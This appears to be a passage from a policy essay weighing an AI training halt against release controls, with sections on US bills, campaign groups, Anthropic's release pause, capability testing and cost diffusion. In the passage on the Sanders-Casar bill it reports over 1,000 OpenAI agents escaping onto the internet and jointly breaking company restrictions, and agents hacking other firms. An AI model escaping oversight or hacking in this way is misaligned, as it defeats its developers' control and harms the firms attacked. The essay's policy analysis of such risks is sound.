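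Most of these conditions are controls on release or help for workers, which critics of a halt often recommend instead. The sponsors would block construction to get these measures enacted. That partly answers the complaint that a halt misses the harms, since the required laws would address them. The condition on jobs is hard to interpret, however. A government can pay for retraining or make layoffs expensive, but it can hardly prevent all displacement, so in practice Congress would decide what the condition meant.

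The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws. This partly addresses the worry that development would move abroad, though it could still move to countries that can make their own chips.

Almost none of the sponsors' reasons depend on an AI takeover. Ocasio-Cortez cited surveillance by the immigration agency ICE and users who make explicit deepfakes of women and children. She also attributed more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025 to AI, according to Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction*, and blamed all of these harms on the absence of federal legislation. But these harms had already happened with existing models. They are good reasons to pass laws on surveillance, deepfakes and layoffs, and they support a moratorium mainly as a way to force Congress to pass them.

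Sanders's opinion piece has a similar difficulty. Only the last of his six reasons not to rush forward was extinction. The others were lost jobs, teenagers' use of AI companions, privacy, deepfakes in politics, and environmental damage. He cited a poll in which 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the *use* of AI, which isn't quite the same as wanting to stop construction. The bill's findings support the next-generation argument better because they include forecasts about future models. For example, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. People who sell AI have reason to exaggerate what it will do, but if Suleyman is even partly right, the worst job losses would come from more capable models than those in use when he spoke.

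The harms on Sanders's long list may also make each other worse, which a critic could miss by taking them one at a time. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explores how harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth and power could compound until together they amount to a catastrophe. For example, a country with mass layoffs needs to agree on who should pay for the unemployed, which is harder if voters can't trust what they see and hear. Slowing AI as a whole might then do more good than the sum of its effects on each harm taken separately. But a government could also keep the harms from compounding by addressing just one of them, perhaps with generous unemployment benefits.

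Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) lists "long-term economic and social stability" among the things to protect, in place of "the future of humanity". She still spoke of "existential harm" to society, but her case depends very little on belief in a takeover.

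### The bill to pause advanced AI

In September, by contrast, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, proposed a permanent ban on *superintelligence* (AI that surpasses human abilities). They also proposed pausing the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After the pause, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

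The two sponsors argued mostly from loss of control. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, described more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that had gotten onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions, as well as agents from three companies that had hacked into other firms. Hacking damages a firm even if humanity is in no danger, so these incidents should also worry people who don't expect a takeover. But this argument gives people no reason to support the pause if they are confident that companies will keep their agents under control.

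The announcement's other main reason doesn't depend on losing control of AI. Researchers had used AI to create new viruses, and Sanders's office warned that people might use it to develop weapons that kill tens of millions. This is a serious argument for restricting some models before they exist, because nobody can recall a virus and the second claim about leaks fully applies. But the kind of model that designed the viruses matters. Hendrycks, for instance, would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. An exemption that broad could leave a specialized virus-design tool unrestricted while the government stopped a general-purpose model that mostly writes code.

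The bill's definition of superintelligence could cover systems that its sponsors' reasons for a ban don't apply to. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defines the term to include systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but also any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A system of the second kind could replace most office workers even if it were perfectly obedient, so someone who worries only about jobs might welcome the ban. The definition might even cover existing models. Hodak thinks today's models already count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI with a roughly human range of abilities. If a court applied similar reasoning to the bill's definition, companies would have to withdraw models that people already use, because the bill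 bans deployment as well as development.

Sanders combined both kinds of reasons in a Senate speech on December 2. He called AI a national emergency and warned of harm to jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. He also cited recent outages that disrupted banks and air travel, which he thought might be the start of catastrophic breakdowns. The Trump administration denied that these were major coordinated cyberattacks, so they are weak evidence about what AI can do. He was most worried that AI could escape human control. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, described the speech as preparing a political fight over existential risk, after his earlier campaigns on data centers and workers.

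His comparisons in the speech fit restrictions on deployment better than a halt to training. He said that officials would investigate a toy manufacturer whose product injured children, and that every state would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick. In both cases the government acts against a product that has reached the public, and neither example shows that it should stop a company from developing a new toy or recipe.

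As Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, the speech had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. The bill had been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September, but Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Sanders plans to bring it back in January 2027.

### PauseAI, ControlAI and Dan Hendrycks

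The campaign groups make a weaker case to someone who doesn't fear a takeover. In a flyer, PauseAI calls the control of AI an unsolved research problem and asks governments for a worldwide pause on "the race to superintelligence". It argues that nobody has a serious plan to safeguard humanity, but that argument doesn't apply if humanity is not in danger. PauseAI also has other concerns, such as democratic control of AI and liability for crimes committed with it, but a government could pursue either one while training continued.

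ControlAI, another campaign group, wants the world to restrict the "development, not deployment" of powerful AI because it believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. If that's true, restricting release would come too late, because the system could become uncontrollable inside the company that made it. But if a model stays inside the company under human control, scammers can't use it to defraud pensioners and teenagers can't become attached to it. Without the takeover premise, ControlAI's reason for restricting development rather than deployment doesn't apply to most of these harms.

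Theft is one exception, and internal use is another, since a company could lay off staff or gain a great deal of power with a model it never released. A member of ControlAI's staff has also argued that a country losing the race to superintelligence would have a reason to attack before its rival gained a decisive advantage. This danger could arise even if the AI obeyed its operators, but only if governments believed that superintelligence was close and would be decisive. A person who finds superintelligence far-fetched may therefore not be moved by this argument, unless they think military leaders take superintelligence seriously.

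Hendrycks gave a different, political reason at the DealBook Summit. He said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". This argument would apply equally well to fraud or layoffs. It also addresses the weak point in the mismatch argument, which is that many of the better-aimed measures have yet to pass. Several large AI companies opposed SB 1047, a much milder measure than a halt, which gives him some support.

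Hendrycks's argument works only if a halt is easier to pass than narrower rules, but the companies would presumably fight a halt even harder. He thinks the midterms showed how strongly voters feel about AI, which lets politicians discuss a pause openly. A pause is certainly easier to explain to voters than a testing standard. But the same voters could also help Congress pass the narrower rules, which would remove the reason for a halt.

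The Center for AI Safety worries about more than runaway AI. Its *AI Risk* warns of disinformation tailored to individual users, chatbots that people regard as friends and that powerful groups use to influence them, and authoritarian governments that use "fact-checking" AI for censorship. More capable models would probably make all three easier. A training halt is an awkward remedy for censorship, because governments would enforce the halt and could exempt their own projects.

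### The benefits a halt would delay

A halt would delay useful models along with harmful ones. Suppose the next generation would do $2 billion of harm a year and $3 billion of good. If a government delays it by a year and nothing else changes, people lose $1 billion on balance. But suppose the delay also lets banks and hospitals make preparations that they otherwise wouldn't make, and these cut the harm to $1 billion a year once the models arrive. The country then gains an extra $1 billion every year, which makes up for the delay after the first year.

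A halt can be worthwhile even when a new generation of models would do more good than harm, but only if people use the time to prepare. Comparing good and harm in dollars also gives a dollar of productivity the same weight as a dollar stolen from a pensioner, and many people would not weigh them equally.

Hendrycks thinks the delay would set medicine back less than people assume. He said that frontier labs other than Google have few people working on health care, and some have one or none, because their revenue comes from coding. His exemption for narrow models would protect much of the medical research that uses specialized AI. But a lab's models can be useful in health care even if the lab has no health care team. A hospital or drug company can build on a general-purpose model itself, just as an insurer can, and it would also have to wait for the next one.

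## The case for controlling release instead of training

A company could train the next model, test it, and withhold it from the public until safeguards or defenders are ready. A hospital's security team might then get the model months before attackers do, instead of waiting for a halt to end. Supporters of this approach can accept that each generation brings new dangers, because they think a company can contain a dangerous model for a while after building it. Dario Amodei, a prominent advocate, runs Anthropic, which has tried parts of this approach.

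### From capability tests to withdrawal

First, testers measure what a trained model can do. To find out whether it helps people make biological weapons, they can run an *uplift trial*, which compares how well people do on related tasks with and without the model. To find out whether it can hack, they can have it look for flaws in real software. On the hacking risk, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models could disrupt banking and critical infrastructure.

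Next, someone compares the test results with a threshold. For instance, a regulator might bar companies from selling the public any model that can break into a typical hospital network without expert help. The threshold is best set before the tests, because afterward the company has a finished product and impatient customers and may be tempted to find the results acceptable.

A model that crosses the threshold can still be given to selected defenders. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that, according to Amodei, the company held Mythos back for four months. A malicious request can look just like an honest one, as with phishing, but choosing the users avoids this problem because Anthropic can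 check who a Glasswing member is.

Before general release, the company needs misuse filters, which check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Suppose the company receives a million requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. The other five malicious requests get through, and the attackers can rephrase the blocked ones and try again. A stricter setting would catch more attackers but also block more legitimate requests, so the company may have to delay general release until it can build a better filter.

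Once the filters are good enough, the company can let anyone use the model. If the model then proves more dangerous than the tests suggested, the company can withdraw it, as long as it hosts the model itself. But a gang that spent a week using the model to find flaws in hospital software would still know about those flaws after the withdrawal.

Tests can also go out of date. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* warns that a model that keeps learning after deployment may change so much that its original safety evaluations are no longer relevant. The think tank concludes that governments should step in during development. A company could instead repeat the tests periodically or switch off this kind of learning in its released models.

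### Testing models like aircraft

Amodei wants to put much of this into law. His June 2026 proposal is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

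A computation threshold does less harm when it triggers testing than when it halts training. The MIRI draft treaty uses one to decide which training runs to forbid, while Amodei would use one to decide which models to test. The developer of a large but harmless model would lose some time and money to testing and could then sell it. One of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 still applies, though, since a small model that specializes in designing viruses could fall below the threshold and go untested.

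Amodei thought a law like this would have been premature in 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take. Anthropic backed transparency laws instead, because it feared legislators would impose expensive requirements and still miss the real dangers. He says the company had this problem several times with its own safety policy, which it could revise more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

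The comparison with aircraft overstates how well anyone can assess AI, because engineers have a mature science of why planes crash. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects assessors under commercial pressure to approve such models anyway, which would leave the public in the same danger. Westover works at the AI Futures Project and worries a great deal about loss of control. Misuse is easier to test for, because testers can try to get the model to help with a crime. A successful attempt proves that the model is dangerous, but testers who fail may have missed a trick that a criminal could find.

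Westover also points out that if a bad test result blocks a release, companies have a reason to avoid the tests most likely to produce one. Amodei's outside testers would help with this, as long as they choose the tests.

Amodei himself doubts that the aviation model will always be enough. He writes that the most powerful systems may soon look less like airplanes and more like material for nuclear weapons, which might call for harsher measures. He adds that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than hacking because attackers have a strong advantage there. Four months of early access might be enough for a hospital to patch its most important software, but probably not for a country to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone.

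### Anthropic's release pause

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The company wanted to test the models better and make them harder to misuse, according to AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026).

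Amodei announced the release pause and the six-week delay in pretraining in the same essay, and some coverage conflated them. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), for example, begins with the release pause but then describes the training delay. The measures differ because training can continue during a release pause, and existing models stay on sale during a training delay.

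The release pause is voluntary, so Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough to resume. Still, Nolan reported that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. A strict release control could slow training in the same way, because a company that can't sell a model until it is secure has a reason to move engineers from building the next model to securing the current one.

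### The US government's controls in June 2026

In early June, the White House issued an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it specified that it created no licensing requirement. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step and asked for more.

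The Commerce Department went much further on June 12, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system.

Under an ordinary licensing system, a company needs permission before it sells something. The executive order required none, but a company that has seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market for nearly three weeks will probably ask first. An informal license can be worse than a formal one, because the company may not know what standard it must meet or how to appeal. The withdrawal also partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's description of an extraordinary intervention, since a single department imposed it without a vote in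 Congress. Amodei's proposal would limit the blocking power to the four risks and add protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

### Time for defenders to adapt

A release control can be useful even if it only delays criminals' access to a capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes an *adaptation buffer* between the first frontier model with a capability and the capability's wide availability. During this limited period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

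Toner's argument rests on the falling cost of any given AI capability, which would also make a long training halt harder to enforce. A government that only wants to monitor the most advanced models can concentrate on a few huge computing clusters, but one that wants to stop novices from hacking the power grid has to restrict a fixed capability that more people can afford every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

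She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay making the capability widely available, and forecasters can recognize sooner that it is coming. Suppose testers discover in January that a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and criminals can download a similar model the following January, so hospitals have 12 months to prepare. If forecasters had seen the danger coming the previous October, hospitals would have had 15 months, and a six-month delay in publishing the downloadable model would have raised that to 21.

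The extra months help hospitals only if someone uses them to prepare. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models' abilities into widely used security software, and planning for recovery after a large attack. For biology, she suggests DNA screening, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want, along with stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers the list as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

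Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as more companies develop advanced AI, and that such controls also block beneficial uses. They present adaptation as a complement to those controls, so their argument is compatible with either halting training or controlling release.

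Toner admits that the strategy may fail if several new threats arrive at once, or if someone invents a technique that suddenly makes already available models much better at hacking. She also excludes AI takeover from her argument, because she is much less confident that people could adapt to it. The argument therefore suits someone who worries only about misuse.

Restricting a new model's release, rather than halting training, lets hospitals prepare for what testers know the model can do instead of guessing at possible attacks. But hospitals then have to trust the developer to keep the model from being stolen.

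### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

A release control can also fail because new models arrive faster than defenders can adapt to them. Suppose developers train a new model every four months, and hospitals need six months to prepare for each one. If hospitals prepare for one model at a time, they will be ready for the first six months after it appears, the second after eight months and the third after ten. If the developers wait for the hospitals each time, they accumulate increasingly powerful models that they can't release but somebody might steal. At that point, the country has to slow training or speed up its defenses.

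Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes three ways to slow progress. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks a full pause would be a blunder because development would later resume from a worse position. He would prepare these mechanisms instead:

- *Input limits* reduce the resources that go into developing AI, especially computing power.
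- *Safety gates* require developers to meet safety standards before they go further.
- *Speed limits* allow only a certain amount of progress in a given time.

A safety check can restrict release or halt training, depending on when developers must pass it. Amodei's June proposal puts the check before release. If a government put the same check before the next training run, developers who couldn't pass it would have to halt training until they could.

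Input limits are the easiest of the three to measure and agree on, but Leicht thinks developers could game them fairly easily. They could also make it easier to automate jobs. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has suggested that his company might move computing power from research to inference. That would slow the development of frontier models, but it would also make more computing power available to companies that want to replace workers, such as an insurer replacing its claims clerks.

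Leicht would use all three kinds in sequence. He also distinguishes pacing from safety legislation, since someone could oppose nearly every safety rule and still want slower progress so that society and defenders have time to react. The June withdrawal was already fairly blunt, and Leicht warns that politicians who become alarmed before anyone has worked out the details will use blunt methods such as closing a lab or banning all new deployments.

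### Use inside the company and theft

Under a release control, the developer can still use the model to build a stronger one, which would bring the next round of public harms closer. Westover compares blocking only dangerous deployments to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

Amodei, a leading advocate of release controls, no longer thinks they are enough by themselves. In June he wanted the government to be able to block deployment. By November he wanted it to be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" too, in a passage that Lifland quotes. Lifland supports this power but expects bitter disagreements about when to use it, because people know so little about how to measure these risks.

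Another option is to regulate the company as a whole. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that rules for frontier AI should often cover a developer's procedures and activities, and might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research or computing each year. Such rules could govern how the company guards its secrets or watches for sabotage by employees, even if it never releases the model.

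Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland's group estimates that even the longer period would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work, including the claims clerk's, by only about three and a half to five months, though the estimate is very uncertain.

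Theft is a more direct threat to a release control. Westover cites recent security failures at AI companies, including one in which researchers from a start-up got inside Anthropic. He adds that thieves may not need the model, since they could steal the algorithms and build their own. Halting large training runs wouldn't protect algorithms that companies have already discovered either. Nolan reported that Anthropic has tightened its internal security. Other frontier developers would have to do the same.

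### Jobs and unequal access

Amodei would let the government block a model for four risks, and unemployment is not one of them. A model that did an insurer's claims work perfectly and couldn't hack anything would pass all the tests and go on sale. He would deal with job losses separately, through the economic measures Anthropic proposed in June. If the losses became large and permanent, he would add long-term income support, perhaps paid for by taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

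A legislature could add job losses to the list, but testers would struggle to assess them. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model explains how to grow a virus, but not how many clerks will lose their jobs, because that depends on what thousands of employers decide to do. Mowshowitz, who wants much stronger action against takeover risk, thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but not the economic and social ones.

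Restricted release also gives some people a powerful tool before others. In an essay listed in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, Leicht predicted in May 2026 that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". A large bank with early access can repair its systems while a small-town hospital waits for access. The bank may also gain an advantage over competitors if it can use the model for other work.

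Some of this unfairness is avoidable. If the maker of a widely used operating system finds and fixes a flaw, every customer can install the fix, including the small-town hospital. Giving early access to makers of common software therefore protects many more people than giving it to individual banks. The AI developer could also limit early users to security work and require them to share what they find.

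### What the companies stand to gain

Developers have money at stake in these choices. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Leicht said that companies worth about $1 trillion base their revenue on selling exclusive frontier models. A long delay before release costs them sales while competitors catch up. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

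Perault objects that rules on development favor large companies, but some release controls would too. If the law required developers to be able to filter requests and withdraw a model, only those that host their models could comply. That would favor companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI over developers that give their best models away. The cost of testing would also favor large companies.

Both companies are trying to shape the rules. Anthropic promised substantial financial backing for its June proposals on testing and job losses. OpenAI published its own plan on June 2, one day after the executive order, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's plan would strengthen the federal government's AI testing center and write several state safety laws into federal law, but it would then stop states from making their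 own rules. Amodei opposes broad limits on state laws, so the companies disagree on at least this point.

Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's caution. Nolan reported that its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened after the November 30 announcement. But rumors had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so investors may have been buying for that reason instead.

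## What keeps spreading after training stops

A training halt would leave most existing models in use, just as Anthropic's pretraining delay left its current models available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Those models would become cheaper, their users would learn to get more out of them, and other developers would copy them. None of this requires a model more capable than today's best, so a halt would not necessarily stop it.

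### Cheaper access to the same capability

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to better chips and algorithms. The number of operations a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and the number needed for a given result in image recognition has halved about every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or about 160 over four years, close to the 200-fold fall on ImageNet.

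They write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)). Here i is the money a developer spends on computation, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, with two results:

- The *access effect*: a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it.
- The *performance effect*: a given amount of money buys better performance.

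Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had earlier described the same two effects for training data.

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first at a few large developers and then spread. Suppose a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual each spend a constant amount on training. The large developer is the first to build a model that can find serious flaws in hospital software. The mid-sized company can build one later, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large developer has a better model, which it can use to find and fix the flaws before the individual's model finds them.

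A training halt would stop the performance effect at the frontier but not the access effect. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar pattern in technologies that reach a natural ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had little left to gain and everyone else could catch up. A halt would impose such a ceiling by law, and the hospital could no longer count on having a better model than its attackers. It might still be able to run more copies of the same model than they could, though that may not help against a biological weapon.

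Most people never train a model, so they care more about the cost of running one. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year (*How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, 2026). At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

A halt would probably slow this fall in costs. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million word-pieces to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to do the same, at roughly a third of the cost. But GPT-5.2 was a new and more capable model, and a halt in April would have prevented it. Better chips and more efficient software would continue to reduce costs under almost any halt. Other savings come from training small models to imitate large ones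 or training models to reason more briefly, and a strict halt could limit both. Nobody has measured how fast costs would fall without new frontier models. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may be too high, because small models that imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score fell fast, but it attributes much of the progress in top scores to the use of more expensive models. The best models therefore may not get cheaper, even as the price of matching earlier ones falls. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price per token halves about every 13 months for cheap models and every 19 months for mid-range ones, with no clear trend for flagships. Flagships often reason at length before answering, and models that do this cost on average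 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

After a halt, no newer model would replace today's best one, so its price would probably start to fall, as the prices of lesser models have. An insurer that can afford the best model only for its most complicated claims this year might use it for every claim in two or three years.

### Open-weight models and distillation

An attacker doesn't have to wait for the best model to become cheap if somebody gives away one nearly as good. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability score, which combines many benchmarks. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored slightly higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August.

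Other measurements show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to seven months in hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute had put that gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't see the private questions, so the longer gap is probably a better guide to work that no public test covers.

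The effect of a halt on the lag depends on who has to stop. If only American companies stopped, Chinese ones, which publish most of the leading open-weight models, could continue. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, and after a halt Chinese developers would have to make more of the discoveries themselves.

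If those developers kept publishing their models, anyone could download the equivalent of today's best American model a year or two after the halt began. Safeguards would matter less than they do now, because people can remove them from downloaded models.

A worldwide halt could stop this, depending on where it set the limit. Epoch AI estimates that several recent open-weight models took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Those runs would exceed the MIRI draft's cap but not PauseAI's computation limit, though PauseAI's separate limit on capabilities would presumably rule them out. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. At that rate, a developer could match Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 within the MIRI cap after about 19 months, unless the draft's restrictions on algorithm research prevented it.

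Developers could also keep distilling models after a worldwide halt, since the models they learn from would still be available. A company can watch for customers who seem to be collecting answers to train on, but it can't easily tell all of them from heavy users. Still, Epoch AI thinks a model below a certain size may never be good at varied, many-step tasks, however much it learns from a larger one. A distilled model might, for example, write a convincing scam email but fail to run the whole scam.

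### Getting more from the same model

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on a limit based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A lower perplexity usually means a better model, so the agreement would set a minimum perplexity for new models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but find several gaps in it. A company could cheat, for instance, by building a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, which would make its measured perplexity infinite.

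Post-training is the larger gap in a halt that covers only pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that developers could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers by post-training alone. If so, they could surely also make the models much better at jobs such as claims processing. Such a halt could therefore still allow large job losses.

Companies can also give a model better *scaffolding*, the software around it that supplies tools and breaks a task into steps. A chatbot that can only discuss a claim becomes much more useful to an insurer once it can open the file, check the policy and send the payment. There is no good public figure for how fast such improvements add up. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, urges AI companies to publish how much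 pretraining, post-training, distillation and scaffolding each contribute, because most of this information is private.

Running a model for longer can also improve its results. In a chart OpenAI published when it introduced its o1 model, using about 100 times as much computation per question raised the score on a mathematics competition from around 20% to around 80%. The chart left out the amounts of computation, and Epoch AI cautions against reading too much into a few points. Still, if the cost of running a given model fell fivefold a year, then in just under three years a run with 100 times as much computation would cost what the short run costs today. Ordinary users could then afford results that only a rich company can buy on the day of the halt.

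A limit on training computation doesn't count the computation used for inference, which is running a model after it has been trained. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that thresholds based on computation may become less useful as developers rely more on inference. Inference also doesn't need the huge, centralized data centers that pretraining does. The report adds that companies could use long inference during training, too. A model can work on a problem for hours, and its developer can then train it to reach the same answer quickly and repeat the process with harder problems. To prevent this, a halt would have to cover post-training.

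The number of AI systems that people can run at once is also growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity to run agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold. A halt to training would leave companies' existing chips running, though it might reduce orders for new ones. This growth matters more for jobs than for rare crimes, because a terrorist needs only one capable model, but an insurer that wants to replace thousands of clerks needs enough chips to handle all their claims.

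### Why a six-week delay changes so little

Anthropic's six-week delay applied to only one stage of one company's work. Amodei called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But when Lifland and his colleagues entered it into their forecasting model, it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the delay. They think this estimate is slightly too low.

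Postponing the run for six weeks has a small effect because the rest of Anthropic's research could continue. Its researchers could improve their algorithms, prepare data and post-train existing models in the meantime, so they might begin the run with a better method. Other companies didn't have to wait. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time on post-training anyway.

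A shorter wait before using each new model for research could have a larger effect. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, if continued throughout the period of rapid automation, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Unlike a delay to a single training run, this wait recurs with each new model and delays researchers' use of that model to build the next one.

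Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They say the delay from the 60-day wait isn't larger because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

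A binding halt for every company, covering post-training as well as pretraining, could delay new capabilities much longer than these measures. The estimates are also for when certain capabilities first exist, not for the amount of fraud or unemployment. They show that starting a large training run late can sound like a long pause but still do little for a clerk whose job depends on the next generation of models.

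A halt that allowed research on algorithms to continue could also end with a sudden jump. Larsen and colleagues call the accumulated but unused progress an *overhang*. Companies could apply it all at once after the halt, and someone might steal it before then. Suppose one generation of AI would have replaced claims clerks in 2028 and the next would have replaced bookkeepers in 2030. If a halt delayed the first until 2030 and both then arrived together, a clerk would have two more years of wages but could no longer retrain as a bookkeeper. Larsen and colleagues point out that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the later rush does more damage than the extra time prevents.

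### Moving chips from research to customers

If companies can't use their chips for training, they will want to use them for something else. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could make frontier companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. That would amount to a pause, because none would be left for training. A milder version would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities.

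The rule would need some protection against evasion. A company could ask an outside customer to generate training data and then buy it back, or it could learn from its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to do either, and it would prefer to place auditors inside them. Companies might also generate a lot of training data before the rule took effect.

Fist and colleagues also want to be able to move computing power and talent away from the most dangerous research if necessary. They would move some to safety and some to inference and new applications, because they see great value in spreading existing capabilities. One of their tests for any policy is that it should slow this spread as little as possible, and ideally speed it up. This makes sense if the main danger is a model that nobody has built yet, but the claims clerk could lose her job sooner,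 as she could under Zuckerberg's suggestion.

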